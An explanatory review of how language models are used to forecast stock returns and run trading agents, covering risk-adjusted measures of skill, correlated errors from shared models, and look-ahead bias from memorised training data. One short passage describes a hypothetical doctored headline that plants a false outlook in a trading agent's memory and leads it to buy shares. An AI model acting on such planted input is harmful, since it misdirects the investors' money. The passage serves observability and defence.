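# Generative AI for market prediction and investment strategy: how reliable it is and whether shared models make the same errors

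## How language models are used in investing, and how skill is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They can summarise an annual report, answer questions about it and write code, and investors now use them to forecast prices and choose investments. Each model's skill is judged by whether an investor who follows it earns more than the normal return for the risks taken. A separate worry is that if many institutions rely on the same few models, one mistake could appear in many portfolios on the same day.

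### From scoring headlines to placing orders

Investors give the models very different amounts of freedom. The most cautious use a model only to turn text into numbers. For example, the model labels a headline as good, bad or neutral for a company, and an ordinary statistical program uses the label to forecast the share's return. The label should reflect the likely effect on the price, so a gloomy article that will not move the price should count as neutral. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version for longer documents. The system answers 27 fixed questions about each company's annual report, records a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each answer, and feeds the scores into a regression that ranks the shares.

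Models with slightly more autonomy recommend stocks. In one design that Zhang and Zhang review, three agents act as valuation, news and accounts analysts and debate which stocks to recommend. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), asset managers owe legal duties to their clients, and most portfolio decisions still need explicit human approval.

Models can also write the investment strategy. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a chain of 44 agents that works out how an institution should divide its money among 18 kinds of asset. One agent classifies the state of the economy, and others each estimate the return and risk of one kind of asset. The agent for large American companies calculates expected return using several textbook methods, then picks one result or blends them. Its final estimate must lie within the range of those results. Another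 21 agents each propose a portfolio, and one of these searches the literature for methods that the system lacks. A further agent compares old forecasts with what happened and rewrites the code. People write the policy document that sets the goals and limits. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, which two of them run, so they have a stake in the idea. They do distinguish whether the process is better than a human team's from whether it is broader and faster.

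A language model has the most freedom in a trading agent, a program that gives it prices, news and the current holdings, and turns its reply into buy and sell orders. Even then, the program can limit the model's influence. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes reports on company news and the economy, but the program chooses the ten stocks by their recent price rises. The formula for the size of each holding gives a coefficient of 0.95 to the ranking by past price rises and only 0.05 to a composite score that is partly based on the news report.

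### One decision, from prompt to filled order

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a trading agent that starts with $100,000 and may hold up to ten of 56 large American stocks. After every fifth day's close, the program sends the model a text prompt. The prompt contains readings on the whole market, the account's cash and holdings, and, for each stock, its recent returns, its distance from past averages and at most three headlines from the last 72 hours, all published before the close.

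The model replies once, with a list of orders in a fixed format. Each order names a stock, an action, an amount and a short reason. If the program cannot parse the reply, the holdings stay as they are.

Orders fill at the next morning's opening price. The account pays 0.05% of the order, a tenth of the overnight price gap, and an allowance for price impact, which is the price change the order itself causes. Wang sets price impact equal to the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily moves) times the square root of the order's share of average daily trading. Suppose the agent buys $10,000 of a stock that rose 1% overnight, typically moves 2% a day and trades $1 billion a day. The three charges are $5, $10 and about 60 cents. For a $10 million order of the same stock, the largest Wang allows, price impact alone would cost $20,000. Larger orders cost more per dollar traded, so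 a strategy that works for a small account may not work for a pension fund.

Trading with real money requires more checks between the model's reply and the order. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,505 agents, all using the same model, that traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. Each call to the model had to end in one action: buy, sell or observe. Software outside the model then checked balances and trade sizes and could reject the action, and the agents could not withdraw money. The arrangement of the prompt also had a large effect. In tests before the launch, when the team moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, mentions of fees in the same model's written reasoning rose from 3% of cases to 74%.

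Some agents also keep a memory between decisions, where an error can persist. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A doctored headline announces an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the agent records in memory that the outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares two days later and 1,000 more two days after that.

Wang's agent traded in a backtest, a replay of past market data to see what a strategy would have earned. Backtests are quick and repeatable, but they are open to look-ahead bias, in which information that did not exist at the time of a simulated decision inflates the result. A real-time trial avoids this by recording forecasts or trades before the outcome exists, but the results take longer to arrive. Most evidence on how agents carry out orders still comes from backtests, replays and dry runs, according to *Agentic Quantitative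 Trading* (2026), and the replays differ in realism. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) compared the methods of 80 systems in *Agentic Trading* and found explicit trading costs for only 47. The test on Chinese stocks in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) charges 0.05% on a purchase and 0.15% on a sale. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) charge nothing in *STOCKBENCH* and acknowledge that this makes trading easier than in real markets.

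### Why returns are harder to forecast than most things

Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a forecast of a share price changes the price once people trade on it. This causes much of the difficulty of investing.

When a company reports good earnings, traders who see the report raise their bids, and anyone who arrives later pays the higher price. A model can therefore judge the news correctly and still earn nothing, unless it supplies something the price does not yet reflect. Good news may not raise the price at all, because prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a strong jobs report, which may raise share prices when inflation is falling and lower them when traders fear higher interest rates.

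In Wang's data, prices reacted quickly to bad earnings news. A stock fell behind the market by 0.79% over the next day when measured from the close on the date of the headline, but by only 0.08%, which is indistinguishable from zero, when measured from the next morning's open, the first price at which the agent could trade. Many companies publish their results in the evening, and nearly all of the fall happened before the market opened the next morning. Hourly prices for ten heavily covered stocks are harder to interpret. They moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings news and company forecasts within about an hour, and a trader who entered at that point gained another 0.41% after costs by the next day's close. With 143 events, the later gain could easily be luck, but the hourly data do not rule out a slower reaction.

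If news that is already out is worth little, an investor can still try to profit before news with a known date, such as an earnings announcement, or after a price has fallen too far. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tests agents in both situations. Knowing the news in advance helps less than one might expect. Zhang and Zhang recount an experiment in which a wealth-management firm showed people the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the American stock market. The participants predicted the market's direction correctly 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust.

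The signals that exist are weak. Wang had a language model score the tone of each day's headlines and compared the scores with the next day's returns, measured from the open. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the scores put the stocks in the right order and 0 if they were useless, was 0.021. Over many stocks and days, that is distinguishable from zero. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, so a trading cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

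A pattern also fades once others trade on it. Suppose a certain kind of headline reliably raises a share's price from $100 today to $101 tomorrow. Investors who notice will buy today until the price is close to $101, which removes the profit even though the forecast was right. If a thousand funds get the same correct forecast from the same model at the same moment, most of them will find that the price has already moved.

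### Separating skill from exposure and luck

A high return is poor evidence of skill. Jia and colleagues' trading account, which used simulated money at live prices, gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 14.4%. But the account also fell as much as 26.8% below its earlier peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund. The language model did not contribute to the result, because the account ran on its fixed fallback rules throughout those months.

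The Sharpe ratio is one way to adjust returns for risk. It divides the average return above the safe interest rate by the volatility of that return. A strategy that earns 12% above the safe rate with a volatility of 24% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. One that earns 6% above it with a volatility of 8% has a ratio of 0.75 and is better, because an investor could borrow to double the stake and earn about 12% with a volatility of 16%. By this measure, Jia and colleagues' account did worse than the index fund.

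But an index fund has a Sharpe ratio too, and it takes no skill to buy one. To find out what an agent's choices added, analysts first remove what the market gave it. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio that is half in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5, so it loses about 10% when the market loses 20%. A factor exposure is the part of a portfolio that behaves like a broad group of stocks, such as large, fast-growing or recently rising ones. Alpha is the average return left after accounting for both, and it is the usual measure of skill. All of them come out of one regression:

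R = alpha + beta × M + (other exposures × other factors) + error

Here R is the portfolio's return above the safe rate in each period, and M is the market's. Wang uses three other factors: small companies minus the index, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus the index, and recent winners minus recent losers. Suppose an agent earns 15% above the safe rate in a year when the market earns 10% above it. With a beta of 0.8, the market accounts for 8 points. If the agent also has an exposure of 0.5 to growth stocks, and growth stocks beat the index by 6%, that accounts for 3 more. Anyone could have earned those 11 points cheaply through index funds, so the estimate of alpha is the remaining 4.

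The estimate still contains luck, the error term in the regression. Take a strategy whose true alpha is 4% a year and whose residual volatility, the yearly size of that luck, is 8%. The usual test is the t-statistic, which divides the estimated alpha by its margin of error, and researchers commonly ask for a value of at least 2. Since luck averages out with the square root of time,

t = (4 / 8) × √years

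and t reaches 2 only after 16 years. Few fund managers would complain about an alpha of 4%, and yet such a strategy falls short of its exposures in about three years out of ten. After a single year it has roughly a 7% chance of showing a t-statistic above 2, against about 2% for a strategy with no skill at all. Even 16 years gives only about even odds of passing, because 2 is the expected value and luck may push the result to either side.

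Wang's backtests fit this arithmetic. Each covered about a year of daily returns, and the typical margin of error was 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to be distinguishable from luck. No language model will stay in use for 16 years, so researchers look for other ways to gather evidence, such as replaying many past years or scoring thousands of single decisions. Wang scores single decisions by replacing each stock the agent chose with a random one from the same industry on the same day. If the random choices do as well, the agent showed no skill at picking stocks, regardless of the account's return.

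### Why accurate models can still fail together

Suppose two pension funds each use a model to judge whether corporate bonds are safe, and each model is right 95 times in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both funds misjudge the same bond about once in 400 cases. If they run identical models on identical data, both misjudge it once in 20. Sharing a model doesn't make either fund's judgments less accurate, but it changes who is left to trade with. When only one fund is wrong, it can sell the bond to the other, but when both are wrong, they both want to sell once the mistake comes to light. Their orders push the price down, and investors who never used the model also lose money.

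Error correlation measures how far two models tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. It runs from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. It is easily confused with herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow others. A manager who thinks a share is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying is herding. Two copies of a model can make the same mistakes even when neither can see what anyone else is doing, so their errors can be correlated without herding.

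Crowding means that many investors hold the same position, whatever their reasons. Index funds crowd by design, and a crowded position may well be right. The danger is that everyone may exit at once. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active cryptocurrency agents bought the same token within one hour. This was clearly crowding, but it is harder to say whether it was also herding. The agents shared a model and watched the same market, so they may have decided to buy independently, or they may have followed a price that earlier buyers had pushed up.

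Economists worry about model monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Using several models helps protect against this, but the number in use can mislead, because a market with three suppliers can come close to monoculture for a day if only one supplier's agents respond to the news. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only the text of an announcement about layoffs. When the text explained the layoffs instead of just stating the facts, the Mistral family's share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although Mistral ran a third of the agents throughout.

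## Backtests of return forecasts, and what the model already remembers

A language model's training text usually covers the years that a backtest replays, including how events turned out. An ordinary statistical rule doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the numbers that the researcher gives it. One way to avoid the problem is to test a model only on dates after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, as the study that started this literature did.

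### Scoring headlines with ChatGPT

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then checked what the price did next. They posted the first version within months of ChatGPT's launch, and the *Journal of Financial Economics* later published the paper. The October 2025 version uses 159,137 headline-company pairs, covering 4,123 American firms from October 2021 to May 2024. The main model is GPT-4, whose training data stop in September 2021, so its training data could not have included the outcomes.

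The prompt tells the model to act as a financial expert and gives it one headline and one company name. The model must answer YES if the headline is good for the share price in the short term, NO if it is bad and UNKNOWN if it is unsure, and explain its answer in one sentence. YES scores +1, NO scores −1 and UNKNOWN scores 0. One headline from December 2023 announced that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

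Each day the researchers formed a long-short portfolio, which bought stocks with good scores and sold short those with bad ones. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. The market exposures of the bought and shorted stocks largely cancelled out, and adjusting for five common factors barely changed the average return. About four-fifths of the headlines came out while the market was closed. For these, the portfolio traded at the next opening price and closed its positions at the end of that day.

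By the time the market opened, stocks with good scores had already risen by 1.27% on average, and stocks with bad scores had fallen by 1.79%. The portfolio would have gained from this overnight move on 93.3% of days, but only a trader who saw the news before publication could have captured it. Between the open and the close, the portfolio earned a further 0.34% a day before costs, so roughly nine-tenths of the movement was over before an ordinary investor could act. The remaining tenth still gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Over 32 months, that is a t-statistic of almost 5, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

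Most of the tradable return came from trades that are difficult to make. The shorted stocks contributed 0.26 of the 0.34 points. Among the smallest companies, a good score rather than a bad one was associated with a next-day return 0.98 percentage points higher, compared with 0.17 points among all the others. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, GPT-4's scores matched the immediate reaction but had no further predictive value, which agrees with Wang's finding that prices absorb earnings news before the next morning's open. Prices kept drifting in the predicted direction after news of share dealings by company insiders (by 0.26%), dividends (0.22%) and presentations at healthcare conferences (0.34%). Lopez-Lira and Tang's explanation is that few investors quickly work out what such news implies, and those who do cannot always afford to trade on it.

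The same strategy performed better with more capable models. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.66 with GPT-3.5 and negative with early models such as GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT. But where there was plenty of data, GPT-4 did only modestly better than more conventional methods. A statistical model retrained every month on past returns, using numerical summaries of the headlines, reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news.

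Trading costs can eliminate the strategy's profit because it replaces nearly all its holdings, long and short, every day. If buying and later selling a stock costs 0.10% in total, the Sharpe ratio falls from 2.97 to 1.29. At 0.20%, costs come to about 0.38% a day, more than the strategy earns. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day avoids most of the trading but also lowers the return, so at a cost of 0.10% the Sharpe ratio rises only to 1.34. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

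The returns also shrank, with the Sharpe ratio falling from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors adopted language models and prices began to respond faster, though they acknowledge that changing market conditions may have contributed. The timing fits their explanation only in part, because more than half of the fall had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT launched in November of that year. The 2024 figure is also very uncertain, since five months of data give it a t-statistic of only 0.8.

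A less flattering explanation is that GPT-4's training had leaked some knowledge from after September 2021, with less of it about later dates. The researchers checked this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4's relative performance improved later in the sample, whereas leaked knowledge should have made it decline.

### When the model has already seen the outcome

Many researchers run today's models on news from 2005 or 2015 because testing only after the training cutoff gives short samples. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that these backtests cannot measure forecasting skill.

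Their argument starts from the question the researcher wants to answer. If the task is to judge the tone of a 2007 article about house prices, the right test subject would be a hypothetical model trained the same way, but only on text written up to 2007. Nobody has that model, so the researcher uses today's model, whose training text describes the crash of 2008. The hypothetical model might have called the article optimistic, while today's model calls it negative. The information about later events comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an answer, rather than from the article.

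The researcher might instruct the model to use only information from before 2008. If its answer then matches what later happened, the model may have followed the instruction and reasoned well, or it may have ignored the instruction and recalled the outcome. A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, because it may be a forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed in 2007, which later accounts in the training data also describe. Whatever today's model answers, the hypothetical model could have given any answer. In the formal version of the argument, the output therefore carries no information about the forecast the researcher wants.

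This worst case holds only if the researcher assumes nothing about how remembered outcomes affect the model's answers. Someone willing to assume, for instance, that a model never answers wrongly when it remembers the outcome could learn something from its mistakes. Still, the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who reports a backtest from before the cutoff, and that burden is heavy if models remember a lot.

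Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, could recall past economic figures when given only the name of the series and the date. From 1990 up to the cutoff, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the monthly unemployment rate and 0.15 for quarterly economic growth. After the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points. For the monthly change in the number of American jobs, the average error was 0.00% in the ten years before the cutoff and 97.4% after it. The later period covers only 17 months, so the exact size of its errors means little, but the contrast is too large to be an accident.

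GPT-4o also gave exact closing levels of the S&P 500 for some dates, and it could nearly always identify the date of a set of front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and for recent years. This is a problem for finance research because tests of trading agents favour large American companies in recent years.

In one test, telling GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 had no visible effect. The model had to say whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, which was true about half the time. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after. For quarters beyond its training data, it was right 40% of the time. An instruction changes the model's input without changing its parameters.

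Even with an instruction to ignore later information, excluding it would be hard because the model would need accurate dates for when each fact became public. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which models dated economic announcements only roughly, sometimes missing by several days. An error of even one day can let a backtest use news that traders didn't yet have. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) tested macroeconomic forecasts for look-ahead bias by changing the dates in the prompts, and no model in the study passed.

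Masking, which means removing names, dates and numbers from the text, is a more serious attempt. It fails if the model can work out what the text is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statement of an earnings call, in which a company's managers discuss results with investors, replaced the names, places, dates and figures with placeholders, and gave it to GPT-4o. The remaining text mentioned shipping delays, design centres and a retail network. The model correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of the calls from each of seven large technology companies. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

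Masking can fail even if the model cannot identify the company, because the model might still recognise the industry or the state of the economy and connect them with what happened next. Similarly, a model that fails a recall test might recall the information when asked a different question. These tests therefore give only a minimum for what the model remembers.

Not every use of a model on old text has this problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew the future. Finding the reported revenue in a document passes this test, unless the model recalls the figure from its training instead of reading it. Rating the document's tone fails, and so does listing the risks it mentions. Although listing risks looks like simple extraction, an analyst who knows which ones later led to losses will pick those out first. Look-ahead bias can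 therefore affect even the cautious approach described earlier, in which the model only labels text and a statistical program does the forecasting.

### Measuring how much of a forecast is recall

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) introduces a test that compares forecasts on days the model seems to remember with forecasts on days it does not. The paper uses Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and a training cutoff of December 2023. The pre-cutoff sample has 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023.

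In the test, the model answers two questions for each headline. The first is the usual forecasting question, in which the model sees the headline and judges whether it is good, bad or neutral for the stock. The second tests recall. The model sees only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day, and either says whether the stock's price went up or down that day or answers "unknown".

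Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers. They define lookahead propensity, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model gives a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". The question contains no news, so any direction it gives must come from something in the training data.

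The photography company Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020 it announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose by about 318% the next day, and newspapers wrote about it for months. Given only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, Llama put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. When shown the original headline, it called the news good with full confidence. A backtest would count this as a successful forecast, although the model could have given the same answer without reading the headline.

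The next step is to find out whether remembered outcomes reach the forecasts. Gao and colleagues treat each forecast as an honest judgement of the news plus a leak. The size of the leak is the surprise in the next day's return, multiplied by how well the model remembers that day and by how readily it uses what it remembers. If memory leaks in this way, forecasts should be more accurate when LAP is high. The regression is

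R = a × S + b × LAP + c × (S × LAP) + company and day averages + error

where R is the next day's return and S is the model's score for the headline, from −1 to +1. The coefficient that matters is c. It should be zero if memory plays no part and positive if it does.

Without the LAP terms, a one-step improvement in the score predicted a next-day return 0.21% higher. With them, the effect was 0.14% on days when LAP was 0 and 0.30% on days when it was 1. The estimate of c was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. So the score's effect seemed about twice as large on days when the model's output indicated knowledge of the outcome.

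*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) raises the open question of how much of the apparent predictability comes from contamination. The regression suggests roughly a third. The average LAP in the sample was 0.41, so recall accounted for 0.41 × 0.162, or about 0.07 points, of the average effect of 0.21. The other two-thirds remain even where the model shows no memory of the day.

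There are reasons to treat the one-third estimate as approximate. LAP measures how strongly the model favors one answer, not whether that answer is right. Going from a certain "down" to a certain "up" in the recall answer predicted a return only about 0.5 points higher, while typical up days and down days in these data differ by more than 2 points, so much of the apparent recall must have been guesswork. The estimate also assumes that price surprises are equally large whatever the LAP. But the slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) report that LAP was by far the highest in 2020, at 0.88, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. News moves prices more in such a year, so forecasts from 2020 might look more valuable even without any memory. However, any memory that the recall question fails to bring out would make the estimate too low.

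The same slides show that the model's memory had mostly faded before its official cutoff of December 2023. Average LAP was 0.39 for 2021, 0.18 for 2022, 0.016 for 2023 and practically zero for 2024. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain less about the last year before the cutoff than about earlier years. By this measure, a backtest on 2020 would have been badly contaminated, but one on 2023 would have been almost clean.

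Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024, whose outcomes the model could not remember. The coefficient c was no longer distinguishable from zero, as expected, but this is weak confirmation because LAP hardly varied any more. It is more informative that the headline score still predicted returns. A one-step increase in the score predicted a return 0.44% higher, twice the effect in the earlier years. Language models can evidently extract something from headlines without remembering the outcome. The result also fits poorly with the idea that the spread of language models had nearly eliminated such signals by 2024, although the two studies use different headlines and measure returns over different hours.

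Memory plays a smaller role in the second application. Llama read the beginning of 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending (spending on buildings and equipment). The outcome was actual spending two quarters later. Forecasts were again more accurate where LAP was high, with a t-statistic of 2.01, which barely passes the usual significance threshold. But average LAP was only 0.03, because few people write about the quarterly investment of an ordinary company. By the same calculation as for headlines, recall accounts for less than 3% of the average effect.

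One result from the earnings calls does not fit the theory. After the cutoff, answers to the recall question should not have predicted anything, yet the tiny remaining difference between P(up) and P(down) still predicted capital spending, with a t-statistic of 2.98. The model cannot have memorized figures that did not yet exist. It may have learned which companies tend to invest heavily, which would help predict spending because this regression removed industry averages but not company averages. If so, the test counts some ordinary background knowledge as memory, and an investor could legitimately use that knowledge.

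### Returns before and after the cutoff

A simpler approach is to compare a model's trading results in a period covered by its training data with its results in a period outside that data. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) did this with an open-source program in which several agents, some modelled on famous investors, analyse stocks and a portfolio manager agent combines their views. The program could hold Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla, and it chose new portfolio weights every month.

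Benhenda picked two periods in which holding the five stocks earned about the same, 25.3% from April to September 2021 and 24.8% from July to December 2024. The first period falls within the training data of the ordinary models. His alpha is the return minus that of holding the five stocks. Unlike the alpha defined earlier, it does not adjust for market or factor exposures.

| Model or rule | Lead over holding the five stocks, 2021 (points) | Lead, 2024 (points) | Change |
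|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small (knowledge ends January 2020) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium (same) | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large (same) | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
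| Hold stocks in an upward trend | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary models beat the five stocks by 14 to 21 points in 2021 but lost nearly all of that lead in 2024. The Pitinf models are commercial point-in-time models, trained or altered by their makers to contain no information from after a chosen date. Both periods came after those cutoff dates, and the Pitinf models' results hardly changed between them.

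Look-ahead bias would produce this result, but results can also change between two half-years for other reasons. The simple rules at the bottom of the table have no memorized data to draw on, yet the rule that buys losers and the random positions each fell by more than 10 points, while the trend rule gained almost 10. A fall of 15 to 22 points is larger, but not by much for a test with five stocks and six monthly decisions in each period. DeepSeek's training cutoff was also July 2024, so its second period was not entirely out of sample.

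Benhenda also argues that larger ordinary models are affected more because they memorise more, but the larger Llama version's performance fell by less than the smaller one's, and it had the best 2024 result of the three. He calls the paper a proof of concept and recommends tests over four or more periods with at least 20 to 30 stocks, including small companies that the training data rarely mention.

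Gao and colleagues' results on headlines are another reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons. Their signal worked better after the cutoff than before it, so comparing only the averages would have shown no sign of contamination. They found the link between recall and accuracy only when they compared individual days.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Masking is the easiest remedy to apply, since it works with any model. Hiding the company's name and the date removes the most direct way for the model to recall what happened to the price. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite work by Engelberg and co-authors in which masked text kept about the same tone and power to predict returns as the original. They also cite Glasserman and Lin, who found that, within the training period, forecasts from anonymised headlines did better than forecasts from the originals. If names mainly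 helped the model recall outcomes, removing them should have made the forecasts worse. Glasserman and Lin suggest that a familiar name also distracts the model, because its general associations with a company affect how it interprets the news, and that in their data this distraction outweighed the benefit of hindsight.

Masking also removes information the model may need. The effect of a lost contract depends on which company lost it, and a model that sees only "name_x" can't take that into account. If a masked forecast performs poorly, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks skill or the mask removed too much. The Ethan Allen example shows why good performance is also open to doubt.

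Point-in-time models address the cause of the memory problem by training only on text from before a cutoff date. A model whose training text ends in 2014 cannot have learned what happened in 2015, whatever the prompt, provided the dates on that text are right. Wrong timestamps on the news that the model later receives can also expose it to future information. The main drawback is limited capability. Training a separate model for every year is expensive, so researchers keep them small. According to Gao and colleagues, DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, ChronoGPT has 1.5 billion, and the largest of the group has 4 billion. They regard such models as good for simple tasks but limited compared with the ones that investors use.

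Model size mattered a great deal in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of news headlines, where a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters showed no significant ability to predict returns after the news. Small models have since improved, but if a small point-in-time model finds nothing in the headlines of 2015, a larger one trained on the same text might still find something. The Pitinf models may avoid this problem, since the largest has more than 500 billion parameters. But they are proprietary, and Benhenda tested them on trading returns without asking recall questions like those Gao and colleagues use.

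A third remedy keeps the large model and corrects its output. Benhenda describes a method by Merchant and Levy in which specialised helper models adjust the large model's scores for each possible next word, to keep both memorised passages and the knowledge behind them out of its output. This avoids retraining and preserves most of a modern model's abilities, but the later knowledge is still in the parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that when a model is trained further to make it forget, nobody can tell from its answers alone whether the training removed the knowledge or only hid it. The same doubt applies to corrected outputs. A researcher can show that the model no longer recalls Kodak's rise when asked, but not that the rise has stopped affecting how it assesses loan announcements.

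Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic, and argue that economists can manage the leakage of test material into training data through careful choice of the model and the research design. Their framework sets out when the average error on a sample is a fair estimate, given the guarantee the researcher has about the training text. An open model with documented training data, tested on later text, can meet that condition. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reply that checking whether a given article was in the training data is not enough, because a model trained without a 2007 article on house prices has still been trained on text about 2008.

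The two groups agree that data from after the cutoff is valuable, but there is often too little of it. Some researchers report a long backtest from before the cutoff and add a short test from after it as reassurance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this does not work when the later sample is small. For example, a model might predict the direction of the market correctly in 60% of 400 months before its cutoff and in 55% of 20 months after it. With only 20 months, luck alone can move the second figure by about 22 points in either direction, so it is compatible with both real skill and pure guessing. If the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main result. Every new model has a later cutoff, so researchers must again wait for new data.

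### A modern method in an old market

A backtest can depend on technology from the future even when the model contains no information from the test period. A researcher in 2026 might train a powerful model on text that ends in December 2014, confirm that it contains no later information, and find that trading on its forecasts would have earned high returns in 2015. No investor could have followed that strategy in 2015, because the transformer, the design on which all these systems rest, dates from 2017, and the computing power and training methods came later still.

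A modern model can legitimately be used to test whether share prices in 2015 reflected everything in the day's headlines. It becomes a problem when an investor reads the backtest as a forecast of future profit, because the backtest assumes a market where nobody else had a similar model. If other funds had used the same model in 2015, much of the gain would have been absorbed into the opening price, as Lopez-Lira and Tang's own theoretical model predicts.

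Hindsight also affects the choice of method. A researcher in 2026 tests language models on old headlines because these models have since proved good at interpreting text. An investor in 2015 who wanted to automate the reading of headlines would have had to choose among the tools available then, many of which didn't work, and the backtest leaves out the money lost on those.

Testing after the training cutoff does not remove this kind of look-ahead, because a model's cutoff comes well before its release. The version of GPT-4 in the headline study dates from 14 March 2023, but the sample begins in October 2021. For more than half of the 32 months, the strategy relied on a model that investors could not yet use, and those months include the two periods with the highest Sharpe ratios, 6.54 and 3.68. An investor who started when the model was released would have seen Sharpe ratios closer to the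 2.33 for 2023 and the 1.22 for early 2024, before trading costs.

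## Backtests of trading agents and of strategies designed by AI

In the headline study, the researchers wrote the trading rule and the model only scored the news. A trading agent also decides what to buy, how much to buy and when to sell. Some newer systems even invent the trading rule. Each extra decision is a chance to show skill, but also one more thing the developer can adjust until the backtest looks good.

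### Two favourable results

StockBench, the test of trading agents by Chen and colleagues, limits the memory problem by using data from 3 March to 30 June 2025, after the training cutoffs of mainstream models. Each of 13 models starts with $100,000 in cash and trades the stocks of 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index once a day. StockBench compares their results with a portfolio that invests equal amounts in all 20 stocks on the first day and makes no further trades.

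The buy-and-hold portfolio gained 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, and the best, a version of Qwen3, gained 2.5%. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 15.2%, and all 13 models had smaller ones. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but their own figures are more favorable to the models.

Still, a lead of two percentage points over four months, before trading costs, could easily come from luck. With 20 stocks, the standard deviation between repeated runs was 1.7 points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The agents also began in cash while the comparison portfolio was fully invested, so their smaller falls may only mean that they had less money in stocks. The results depended heavily on the stock list too. The agent running on Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5%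 with 30. GPT-OSS-120B followed almost the same pattern (−5.7%, +2.5% and −0.9%), which suggests that the list mattered more than the model.
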